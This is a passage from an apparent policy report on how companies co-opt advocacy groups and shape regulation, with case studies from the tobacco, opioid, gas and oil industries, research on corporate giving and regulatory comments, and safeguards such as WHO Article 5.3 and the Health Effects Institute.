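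McCoy and colleagues had more trouble finding out how much money was involved. Only 59 groups published the size of their donations, mostly as ranges, some with no upper limit. Of those 59, at least 11 got a tenth or more of their revenue from industry, 20 got less than a tenth, and the other 28 had published too little to tell. Only 12 of the 104 groups had published a policy on conflicts between their mission and their donors. A later study of the 50 richest groups found that 37 had board members with past or present industry ties, according to ClearHealthCosts (2023). The two studies counted different kinds of ties, so this doesn't necessarily mean that ties have increased.

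Smaller groups take industry money too. Cleveland Clinic (2017) describes a survey its researchers sent to the leaders of 439 patient groups, a random sample of the 7,865 identified in the United States. Policy & Medicine reports that 289 replied. The typical group had revenue of about $300,000, and 67 per cent of groups received some industry money. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports that 12 per cent of the funded groups got more than half their income from industry.

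In the same survey, 22 leaders (8 per cent) said they felt pressure to conform to the interests of corporate donors. Even if all 22 led groups with industry money, that would be only about 13 per cent of the funded groups. This is some evidence that open pressure is uncommon, but it depends on leaders noticing pressure and being willing to admit it. A donor that chooses groups it already likes also has no need to apply pressure. The Transmitter pointed out that the survey did not examine the groups' lobbying or their positions on legislation, so it can't show whether funded groups behaved differently from unfunded ones.

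In December 2011 the news organisation ProPublica reported that drug and device companies had supplied 90 per cent of the American Pain Foundation's $5 million income in 2010. The foundation was an advocacy group for people in chronic pain. Its donors included makers of opioid painkillers, and its guides for patients and policymakers played down the risks of those drugs. In May 2012 the US Senate Finance Committee wrote to the foundation and several companies asking about their financial ties. The foundation's board voted to dissolve it the same day, blaming its finances.

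The foundation depended on the industry's money and its guides helped its donors, but that doesn't prove the money changed its opinions. In the 1990s and 2000s, many doctors believed that their colleagues were leaving severe pain untreated. The foundation could have held that view without company money, but far fewer people would have heard it.

### The Sierra Club and natural gas

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry. Most of it came from the gas producer Chesapeake Energy and its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The club kept the gifts anonymous and spent them on Beyond Coal, its campaign against coal power stations. Gas competes with coal to generate electricity, so the donors and the club both opposed coal.

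In the same years the club's executive director, Carl Pope, promoted gas as a bridge from coal to renewable energy and appeared in public with McClendon. Meanwhile, some local chapters, whose members lived near proposed wells, opposed fracking, the method that had made the gas boom possible. Michael Brune replaced Pope in 2010 and learned of the donations. The club stopped taking them and, by his account, gave up about $30 million more. *Time* magazine revealed the donations in February 2012, and later that year the club was running a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas.

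The money could plausibly have softened the club's position on gas. The timing fits, and taking $25 million from a gas company gave the club a reason to criticise gas less. But many environmentalists without such funding also saw gas as a cleaner bridge fuel at the time. The club reversed its position under a new leader, when new research on methane leaks and complaints about polluted water were changing many of those environmentalists' minds.

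The club also gained from its cooperation. Beyond Coal helped block many proposed coal plants, and American coal generation more than halved between 2010 and 2020, although cheap gas probably contributed more than campaigning. The club could afford to change course partly because it had other donors, including Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, who pledged $50 million to Beyond Coal in 2011. The American Pain Foundation had no comparable alternative source of funding.

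### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

A company that can't win over existing critics can pay for a new organisation and hire a critic to run it. On 13 September 2017 Derek Yach announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged it about $80 million a year for 12 years. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of the press coverage, notes that Yach had once headed the World Health Organization's tobacco programme. He had also co-written the 2001 exposé of the tobacco industry's influence over cigarette testing.

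The foundation said it operated "free from the control or influence of any third party", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. Its legal documents gave it some independence by letting two thirds of the directors change its bylaws and, with them, its research priorities. But in a critique reproduced by Tobacco Tactics, the McCabe Centre, an Australian organisation that works on cancer law, argued that the board would probably include few people, if any, who disliked Yach's arrangement with the company. It also argued that the company had tied its pledge to the existing priorities. The directors could therefore change these priorities only by risking nearly all of the foundation's income.

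The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation in 2017. When the foundation asked again in January 2019, the director-general refused and told governments not to work with it either, according to *Public health round-up*. The foundation's tax returns up to 2023 listed Philip Morris International as its only funder.

In September 2023 the foundation announced the end of the pledge agreement, and the company made a final payment of $122.5 million. The next month Clifford Douglas, a veteran anti-smoking lawyer, became the foundation's president. Philip Morris had asked Mongoven's firm for information about him in 1992, when he worked for the American Lung Association. In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, and it says it no longer accepts tobacco industry money. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris International's Massive Public Relations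 Campaign* attributes the changes to the foundation's failure to win acceptance in public health.

The new arrangement removes the worst feature of the old one, the threat of losing next year's payment. But the foundation still began the new arrangement with the company's money, and its mission suits a company that sells heated tobacco and other alternatives to cigarettes. The mission has some merit, because smokers who switch completely to a less harmful product may well benefit. However, the foundation mostly failed as an attempt to absorb the company's critics, because the main health bodies stayed away.

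### Front groups

A front group presents itself as independent while a company controls or secretly pays for it. The National Smokers' Alliance, for example, campaigned for smokers' rights, but the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had created it for Philip Morris. A front group differs from a co-opted charity, which had its own members and purposes before the company got involved.

Companies can get a similar effect by working through genuine organisations. Philip Morris did this in Massachusetts when it opposed a requirement to disclose cigarette ingredients. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that the company polled the public to find out which other industries would be most useful to bring into the dispute. It then used trade associations and businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition.

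The difference between a front group and a funded charity can be very small. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group run by a Colorado professor. The company's chief health officer edited the group's mission statement and helped choose its leaders. The group emphasised lack of exercise as a cause of obesity and shut down after the company's role became public.

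### What happens after a donation

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) is the best attempt to measure how common these practices are. When a US agency takes comments on a proposed rule, it may give more weight to a charity that agrees with a company if the two seem unconnected. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large companies. Their data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 charities.

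Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and charity over time, testing whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a donation or the year after than in other years. Comparing pairs with and without donations would mislead, because a drug company tends to fund health charities and both tend to comment on health rules.

A company and a charity were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had recently donated to the charity. In an average year, about 18 of every 10,000 possible pairs did so. A recent donation was associated with about 13 more per 10,000, an increase of 76 per cent. The increase was 46 per cent in a stricter comparison, which allowed for each company and charity being busier in some years than others. In that comparison, donations made in the year after a comment showed no such link, which makes it less likely that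 the pairs had simply grown closer in general.

To compare the comments, Bertrand and colleagues used a computer to convert each one's vocabulary into a set of numbers, giving more weight to unusual words. After a donation, the charity's comments were closer to the company's by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to the 52nd. The result is also statistically weak, as it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for significance.

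Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was, because similar words can express opposite opinions. Donations were not clearly related to whether a grantee's score matched the company's. The researchers take this as a sign that grantees were not using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. But the donations also didn't measurably bring the tone of the comments closer together. The score relies on a list of negative words, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the program used on the university energy centres.

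Finally, they found that when a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was about 16 per cent of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. Accounting for the company's lobbying spending made no difference. This suggests that the company got more attention, though not necessarily a more favourable rule, because the measure covers the agency's explanation and not the text of the rule.

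Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Charities may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give to charities that already agree with them just when a comment would be useful. The data can't separate the two.

Even if the second explanation is right, the company's donations can mislead a regulator. Suppose ten charities care about a proposed rule. Five agree with the company, five disagree, and each has a one in five chance of finding the time and money to comment. The agency can expect one comment from each side. If the company gives the five that agree with it enough money for all of them to comment, the agency will get five comments on the company's side and about one against. Every comment is sincere, but the agency will think that charities overwhelmingly support the company. Industry money can bias a scientific literature in much the same way, by funding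 researchers whose methods already suit the sponsor.

Most corporate charity probably isn't politically motivated. An earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 per cent of it may be. Both papers study giving by company foundations. According to the 2021 paper, outsiders can't trace gifts that companies or their executives make directly.

### Did the groups already agree, and did they win anything?

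Defenders of these relationships make two good points. The first is that donors choose groups that already agree with them, so the money doesn't change anyone's position. This may well be true of the American Pain Foundation, and partly true of the Sierra Club.

The Florida conference of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The utility's donations doubled in 2014, when it was asking state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy efficiency goals. The Florida NAACP filed comments supporting the utility, copied word for word from the utility's lobbying materials. The regulators cited those comments and cut the efficiency goals by 90 per cent. The organisation's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utility. This is close to proof that the company bought the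 group's public position, but it doesn't show that the comments changed the decision, because the utility was also lobbying the regulators itself.

The leader of a Baptist church in Cleveland had raised concerns about a pricing plan from the utility FirstEnergy, and members of his congregation had marched against it. In 2016 the church received $100,000 from the utility's foundation, and he was the lead signer of a letter supporting the plan. In 2009 the international charity Save the Children received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. It stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks the next year, but denied that the two were connected.

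Donors can also influence groups by withdrawing their money. After the St. Louis branch of the NAACP criticised coal to the federal environmental regulator, it asked Peabody Coal, a regular donor, about a missing grant. The company replied, "We only give money to our friends". The branch hadn't changed its mind, but any other group that heard the story would know that it might lose funding if it criticised a donor. In 2019 the NAACP's national office warned its branches about these tactics.

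The second defence is that a group which works with a company can win improvements that protest alone would not. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, worked with McDonald's to reduce waste. It took no money from the company, and McDonald's gave up its foam burger boxes, a change any customer could verify. AI companies have begun to make alliances too, as OpenAI did with the children's group Common Sense Media over a proposed California child safety measure.

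To judge a concession, it helps to ask what it cost the company and whether the group could still criticise the company afterwards. McDonald's had to change its packaging across the country, and its partner had no grant from the company to lose by criticising it. Nestlé's promise to follow the marketing code would also have been costly if the company had fully kept it. Philip Morris offered to work on youth smoking laws that threatened few of its sales. The Sierra Club's campaign damaged the coal industry, but the club's donor was in the gas industry, which competes with coal, so the campaign's success is no evidence that the club could win anything from gas companies.

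### Warning signs in campaign groups and charities

Industry money by itself says little about patient groups, since 83 per cent of the large ones report taking it. These signs are more specific, and the most informative come first:

1. A group submits text that the company wrote. Besides the Florida comments, several of FirstEnergy's grantees gave written testimony in 2019 in favour of a bailout for the utility's bankrupt subsidiary, and the files showed that a lobbyist for the subsidiary had created them. Coalitions do share drafts for honest reasons, but they usually say so.
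2. A group changes its position soon after a gift, or loses a gift soon after criticising the donor. New evidence or a new leader can explain the first of these more easily than the second.
3. One company or industry provides most of a group's income. This was true of the American Pain Foundation and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but of only about one in eight of the funded patient groups in the Cleveland Clinic survey.
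4. A partnership covers only problems that are cheap for the company to fix, or that mainly affect its competitors.
5. A group comments on a technical subject far from its usual work. A homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to the US telecoms regulator in support of a merger between AT&T and T-Mobile. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the merger was announced, and the shelter did not mention this to the regulator.
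6. A company praises its partners as reasonable and calls its other critics extremists. Philip Morris planned to do exactly this, but companies also say it when they believe it, and sometimes they are right.
7. A group hides who its donors are or how much they give. The Sierra Club did this with the gas money, but so do many charities whose donors simply want privacy.

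## Why companies support regulation and what they ask for in it

Companies and their critics sometimes ask for the same law. American railroad executives came to support federal regulation in the 1880s, once they decided that it was coming anyway and that they could shape it. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) compares them with Philip Morris, which spent years asking Congress to let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

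### What a company stands to gain

The same rule can cost a small company far more per unit sold than a large one. Suppose a new safety test costs every cigarette maker $10 million a year. A company that sells a billion packs pays one cent a pack, but a company that sells 20 million pays 50 cents. If both earned 40 cents a pack before the test, the small company now loses 10 cents a pack and closes. If three companies of that size close and the large one picks up all their customers, it earns an extra $24 million a year from a rule that costs it $10 million.

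A law can also help a company in court, because the company can tell a jury that it followed the government's rules. The law may override stricter state or local laws, which is known as pre-emption. Supporting regulation can also improve a company's reputation. A lawyer for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, said that backing FDA regulation would help establish the company as the "most responsible" cigarette maker, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Philip Morris also thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to get it from a Republican Congress rather than wait for a Democratic one.

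Some companies sincerely support regulation. A company that spends money on safety may lose customers to cheaper rivals that don't, so it has a reason to want a law that applies to all of them.

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this kind of support in the late 1970s, when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates the point with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the legal sellers were shut.

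The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on politics. But the bootleggers' profit doesn't make the law bad, since closing the bars may still reduce drinking. Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

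In the 1990s Philip Morris and other companies fought the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. A few weeks before the ruling, Philip Morris announced that it was open to some FDA regulation. Like Project Sunrise, this was partly an effort to repair its image. Its internal documents also mention its share price, staff morale and position in lawsuits, according to *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), by the public health researcher Michael Siegel. The company's market research found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, 2005).

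Congress passed the law in June 2009. It banned words such as "light" and "mild", required larger health warnings, restricted marketing to young people and let the FDA order changes to cigarettes.

The law was much stricter with new products than with existing ones such as Marlboro. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that products on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA approval. The maker of a new product had to show that selling it was appropriate for protecting public health, unless the product was substantially equivalent to an existing one or a minor modification of it. *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) found it difficult to imagine a new conventional cigarette meeting that standard.

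This rule makes it harder to launch another deadly product, but it can also hold back less harmful ones. The FDA extended the law to vapes in 2016. *Philip Morris, Altria Shares Decline Following FDA's Juul Ruling* (Jacob, 2025) reports that Juul waited five years for the agency to authorise its vapes, and that a ban in 2022 nearly bankrupted it. The rule also hurt Altria, Philip Morris's parent, which told the US competition regulator that it had withdrawn its own vapes partly because they could not meet the FDA's requirements. Altria also lost nearly all of the $12.8 billion it had paid for a stake in Juul.

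Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes when the law passed. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill because they expected limits on advertising to keep smokers with the brands they already knew. Lorillard called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act", CBS News reported. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which led the health groups' support for the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris.

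Barker is less sure, because the 1998 settlements had already removed most cigarette advertising and further limits might shrink the whole market, including Philip Morris's sales. The company's market share had slipped to about 46 per cent by 2024. Its lead might have shrunk faster without the law, but the figures aren't evidence that the law gave it a monopoly.

Health groups split over the bill. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, wrote in *FDA legislation* that 63 major American health organisations supported it. He thought campaigners should judge a bill by whether it would save lives, regardless of which companies backed it. Siegel feared that the law would give cigarettes an FDA "stamp of approval", persuade states that the problem was solved and essentially end lawsuits against the industry. Some campaigners also resented the Campaign for negotiating with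 Philip Morris without them.

Both sides gave way on some clauses:

| Subject | What Philip Morris or the industry wanted | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | No FDA power to do so | Left bans, and the removal of all nicotine, to Congress |
| Changing cigarettes | No changes that would make them unacceptable to adult smokers | Set no such limit, but told the FDA to consider technical feasibility and the risk of a black market |
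| Menthol | An exemption | Banned other flavours but left menthol to the FDA |
| State and local rules | Uniform national standards | Overrode their product standards, except on fire safety, but returned some power over advertising |
| Lawsuits | Protection from damages claims | Left companies' liability unchanged |

The health groups did well on lawsuits and on changes to cigarettes, but Philip Morris kept menthol cigarettes, which accounted for more than a quarter of the market. The FDA did not propose a menthol ban until 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

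Reynolds and other companies challenged the law's advertising limits in court within months, but Philip Morris did not join them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. In December 2024, however, Philip Morris sued over the graphic warnings that the FDA had designed under the law. A federal judge threw out the warning rule in September 2025, according to Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. By April 2026, Reynolds had argued to an appeals court that Philip Morris should not be the only company free to ignore the rule, because smokers might think Philip Morris's cigarettes were safer.

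### What pre-emption does

A national law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can stop them from going further, which is called pre-emption. Companies have a fair argument for uniform rules, because making a different product for each of fifty states is expensive. But states and cities often try stricter rules before the national government does, and pre-emption can prevent that.

In 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs and, in return, barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz and colleagues argue that the industry won in the long run. The restriction on states and cities stood until Congress partly repealed it in 2009, and the warnings helped companies defend themselves against lawsuits by sick smokers.

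Fire safety went differently because no law stopped the states from acting. The tobacco industry blocked federal rules for cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them, but New York began requiring such cigarettes in 2004, and by 2011 every state had passed a similar law.

The 2009 law prevents states from setting most product standards, such as a limit on nicotine, but still lets them restrict sales. California and Massachusetts have used that power to ban the sale of menthol cigarettes. So when a company asks for "one national standard", it is worth checking which state powers would survive.

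### British American Tobacco and the EU's test for new laws

British American Tobacco tried to change how the European Union judges every proposed law, including those unrelated to tobacco. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the campaign from about 700 internal documents and 16 interviews.

The company wanted the EU to require impact assessments, in which officials estimate a law's likely costs and benefits before proposing it. Such a requirement can be good government, but the company's documents show that it hoped to use it to stop bans on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising.

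Costs to business are usually easier to count than benefits to health, and companies hold much of the cost data. Suppose a smoking rule would cost businesses €60 million next year and prevent 100 deaths about 20 years later. If officials value each prevented death at €2 million, the benefit is €200 million. Assessments usually give less weight to future benefits, and a discount of 4 per cent a year reduces the €200 million to about €91 million. The rule still passes because the benefit exceeds the cost, but it would fail if companies put the cost at €120 million, even if nobody disputed the medical evidence.

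A consultancy advised British American Tobacco to work through a "front" organisation and recruit other large companies. Shell, the chemical company ICI and the drug maker Zeneca were among those that joined. The European Policy Centre, a respected Brussels think tank, set up a forum for them, and they lobbied governments that were about to revise the EU treaty. In a protocol added in 1997, those governments told the European Commission to consult widely and to keep burdens on businesses and citizens proportionate. British American Tobacco called this an "important victory".

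The documents prove that the company planned the campaign and hid its sponsorship. The Commission staff whom Smith and colleagues interviewed did not know that a tobacco company had been involved. It is less certain that the campaign caused the change, because European employers' groups already wanted cost-benefit tests and Britain, which proposed the protocol, was sympathetic. A company reporting on its own lobbying also has reason to exaggerate its effect.

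The Commission introduced its current style of assessment in 2002. It was supposed to weigh economic, social and environmental effects equally, but more than half of the 137 assessments from 2005 and 2006 did not contain the word "health". Chemical companies used industry-funded assessments to delay and weaken a major EU law on hazardous substances. By 2010, tobacco companies had delayed EU tobacco laws but had not seriously weakened them. *It will harm business and increase illicit trade* describes how they also used cost arguments against plain cigarette packs in Britain. Parliament still approved the packs in 2015.

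### Oil companies and a price on carbon

In January 2007 ten large companies, including BP, joined four environmental groups to found the US Climate Action Partnership. ConocoPhillips and Shell joined later that year. The partnership asked Congress for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. At $15 each, 5 billion permits a year would be worth $75 billion, so companies care a great deal about who gets them free. Duke Energy's chief executive, Jim Rogers, often said that companies that took no part in negotiating the rules would lose out under them.

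The partnership's 2009 proposal called for deep cuts in emissions and for many permits to be given out free. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill along these lines in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill gave the electricity industry about 35 per cent of the permits and oil refiners about 2 per cent, though refiners would also have needed permits for the emissions from the fuel they sold. BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, while Shell stayed. ConocoPhillips complained that the bill penalised American refineries and neglected natural gas.

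The oil companies' support may have been sincere but conditional on getting what they considered a fair share of permits. The environmental groups did more than lend the companies credibility, since they accepted free permits for polluters and got a binding cap through one house of Congress.

Exxon never joined, and in January 2009, as Congress prepared to debate the cap, its chief executive said he preferred a carbon tax. In 2017 the company became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed a tax that would replace many carbon regulations. The council's original plan would also have ended lawsuits against companies over their past emissions, but the council later dropped that part.

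In 2021 a reporter from Greenpeace's investigations unit posed as a recruiter and recorded the Exxon lobbyist Keith McCoy saying that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company "a talking point". Exxon's chief executive said that McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position. The Climate Leadership Council, which advocates a carbon tax, suspended Exxon.

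The recording is good evidence that at least one senior lobbyist saw the carbon tax as public relations, though McCoy may have been showing off to a possible employer. Exxon also had a commercial reason to want the tax, which would have hurt coal more than the natural gas Exxon sells. But Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who sponsored several carbon fee bills, repeatedly complained that oil companies did nothing to help pass them. Exxon's lack of help makes McCoy's account more believable.

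### Comparing speeches with clauses

A company commits itself to very little by supporting regulation in general. Readers can judge its support by the clauses it drafts, the ones it opposes and the ones it concedes to get a deal. AI companies have begun to circulate their own bills, which makes these choices easier to see.

Philip Morris said in 2000 that it favoured "sensible" regulation. That year its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill without protection from certain damages claims. In 2002 the company said that the bill health groups wanted did not differ significantly from two others that it supported. Myers (2002), in *If Philip Morris is Serious About FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, asked why the company didn't then endorse the health groups' bill.

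Talks on a tobacco bill broke down in 2003, and Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes. Myers (2003), in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, replied that the health groups had offered to leave that power to Congress. He blamed a list of other clauses, including one that would have let companies challenge orders to remove harmful substances and another that would have stopped states from restricting tobacco marketing. Myers was a party to the dispute, but his list is specific enough to compare with the final law. By 2009 Philip Morris had accepted a bill that returned some power over marketing to the states and left its liability in court unchanged, so its support was much more valuable than it had been in 2000.

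A company can also have honest reasons to oppose a clause, because bills contain mistakes. BP said it favoured a carbon price but spent about $13 million in 2018 to defeat one in Washington State, arguing that the measure exempted too many large polluters. In 2021 it backed a different carbon price there, which lawmakers passed, so anyone who looked only at the 2018 vote would have misjudged the company.

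### Warning signs in support for regulation

- A company supports regulation in general but opposes each serious bill, or backs only the weakest. This means more if the company won't say what changes would win its support.
- The company insists on protection from lawsuits or on pre-emption. Uniform rules can be useful, so the strongest sign is a demand to cancel stricter local laws without an equally strict national one.
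- The law exempts products already on sale and demands much more evidence from new ones. Lawmakers often do this to avoid disrupting a market, but it is harder to justify when the old products are the more dangerous ones.
- The market leader supports a bill that its smaller rivals oppose. This is weak evidence, because rivals also oppose good rules that cost them money.
- The company supports a law and later sues to stop the rules that put it into effect. Some of those rules may be unlawful, so the pattern matters more than a single case.
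- A think tank or business coalition campaigns for a neutral-sounding change in how governments make laws, without saying which companies began or paid for the campaign. Outsiders may not see this for years. British American Tobacco's role in the EU campaign became public mainly through the released tobacco files.

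## Rules that have kept research and oversight independent

Governments, courts and medical journals have tried several kinds of rules to stop companies from co-opting the people who check them. These rules differ in what they cost and how much evidence supports them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Officials meet the industry only when they must, and refuse its money and drafts | Less knowledge and money | Goes with stronger tobacco laws, but may not cause them |
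| Separating money from control | Companies pay, but other people choose and judge the work | Needs a second funder or a legal order | A few well-documented successes |
| Commitment in advance | Researchers say what they will measure before they see results | Less freedom to follow up surprises | A large fall in positive results, with several possible causes |
| Disclosure | Advisers and researchers declare who pays them | Cheap, but can make advice worse | Mixed |
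| Counterweight | A public interest group gets information, a seat and a right to sue | Slower decisions, and the group needs staff | Mostly theory, with some support from workplace safety |

### Keeping the industry out

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, takes the strictest approach. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which member governments agreed on in 2008, start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

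Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" to regulate them, and in public where possible. They should refuse the industry's gifts, partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws, and keep its employees off advisory committees. Companies should have to report their production, marketing spending, lobbying and donations, so governments can still get information. Governments can also accept money that a law or legal settlement requires the companies to pay.

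Few governments have done all this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the specific recommendations. The average country had acted on about four of them (16 per cent), and only eight countries had acted on more than half. Most of the measures were general conflict-of-interest rules that did not stem from the treaty. The count probably missed some unwritten practices, but it also gave full credit for partial measures.

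Companies get around the rules by approaching other parts of government or by using third parties. Fooks and colleagues found that only four countries had rules against accepting industry drafts that explicitly covered third parties, and only two had formal rules that explicitly covered ministries other than health. In Bangladesh, a health advocate recalled that the health ministry had invited British American Tobacco onto the committee for a 2005 tobacco law. Health officials there have since changed their practices, but *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* reports that other ministries know little or nothing of Article 5.3. *European Union implementation of Article 5.3* reports that the European Commission would not accept that the article should cover its own legal service, although law firms were lobbying for the industry.

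Companies can also get around these rules through members of parliament. In Slovenia, 38 members proposed a three-year delay to plain cigarette packs. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that the country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied their written justification from industry lobbyists. In Brazil, a senator who introduced a bill to legalise e-cigarettes in October 2023 admitted that the industry had helped draft it. She had visited a Philip Morris International factory in Italy on a sponsored trip that May.

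Assunta's index scores countries from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more interference. Of the 90 countries with scores for both 2023 and 2025, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Campaign groups assign the scores from public information, so a country with an active press may look worse than a secretive one.

It is hard to say how much Article 5.3 achieves where governments do apply it. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries' interference scores with the strength of their tobacco policies, which were scored from 6 to 29. Countries that scored 10 points higher on interference scored about 0.9 points lower on policy, and 72 countries showed a similar pattern. But a government that takes smoking seriously will probably both keep the industry at a distance and pass strong laws,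 so this pattern could appear even if keeping the industry away had no effect on the laws.

For *Implementing the World Health Organization Framework Convention* (2026), Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues held group discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 Indian states that had adopted rules to limit tobacco industry interference. Participants thought the rules had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies turn down industry money. These are impressions, mostly from people who worked on tobacco control. Fewer than half of the states had an oversight committee that had ever met to discuss the rules.

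Exclusion also depends on a condition that few other industries meet. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so health officials have little reason to help tobacco companies succeed. Drug regulators want companies to develop good drugs, so they can't treat every meeting with them as a threat.

### Letting companies pay without letting them choose

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle manufacturers set up in 1980, studies how air pollution affects people's health. A 1977 law had made manufacturers responsible for any health risks from their new emission controls, so they needed research that the EPA would believe. The institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired during the Watergate scandal.

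The Health Effects Institute typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 makers of vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). If the 28 companies had paid equal shares, one leaving in protest would have cut the budget by less than 2 per cent, though all of them leaving together could have cut it by half.

An independent board governs the Health Effects Institute, one committee of scientists selects and oversees studies, and a second reviews the results. According to the institute's *About HEI*, the two committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The review committee publishes a commentary with every report, so readers can see its criticisms. Its members can serve at most two four-year terms. Sponsors help shape the five-year research plan, but the institute does not advocate policies for them or anyone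 else.

The best-known test of this arrangement involved the Harvard Six Cities Study. Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 people found a 17 per cent gap across a larger set of cities. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles, the soot and other tiny specks that people breathe deep into their lungs.

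Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, and critics accused it of relying on "secret science". Harvard and the cancer society then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to the team it chose.

The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on. A separate panel of the review committee then judged the finished work. Companies could therefore say what they wanted checked, but they did not control who checked it or what the team concluded.

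Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It got 28 per cent for the Six Cities Study and 18 per cent for the cancer society's, close to the original results. It then analysed the data in many other ways. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, and when the team allowed for this, the link between particles and deaths weakened but remained. Sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, also seemed to play a part. The institute published these complications along with the confirmation, and its reviewers warned that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

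The result is good evidence that an institute with half its money from industry can uphold a finding that industry dislikes. The test was less severe than it could have been, because the finding was most costly for fossil-fuel power stations, as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes, and the institute's main sponsors made vehicles. Its work on diesel exhaust came closer to the sponsors' own products. In 1999 one of its panels judged that the available studies of railway workers could not support a numerical estimate of diesel's cancer risk, a conclusion that suited engine makers. In 2015 another panel judged that newer studies of truck drivers and miners could support such an estimate.

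The design is fairly cheap. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). But it depends on continued government funding. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported that the EPA began breaking up its research office in 2025. The institute lists that office among its sponsors.

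### An anti-smoking foundation paid for by cigarette companies

The 1998 settlement between US states and the cigarette companies used a legal order instead of a second funder. It required the companies to pay for a national foundation against youth smoking, first called the American Legacy Foundation and now the Truth Initiative. They had to pay $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 for public education alone. The companies chose none of the foundation's directors. Associations of governors, attorneys general and state legislators chose six, who then chose five more with expertise in health or related fields.

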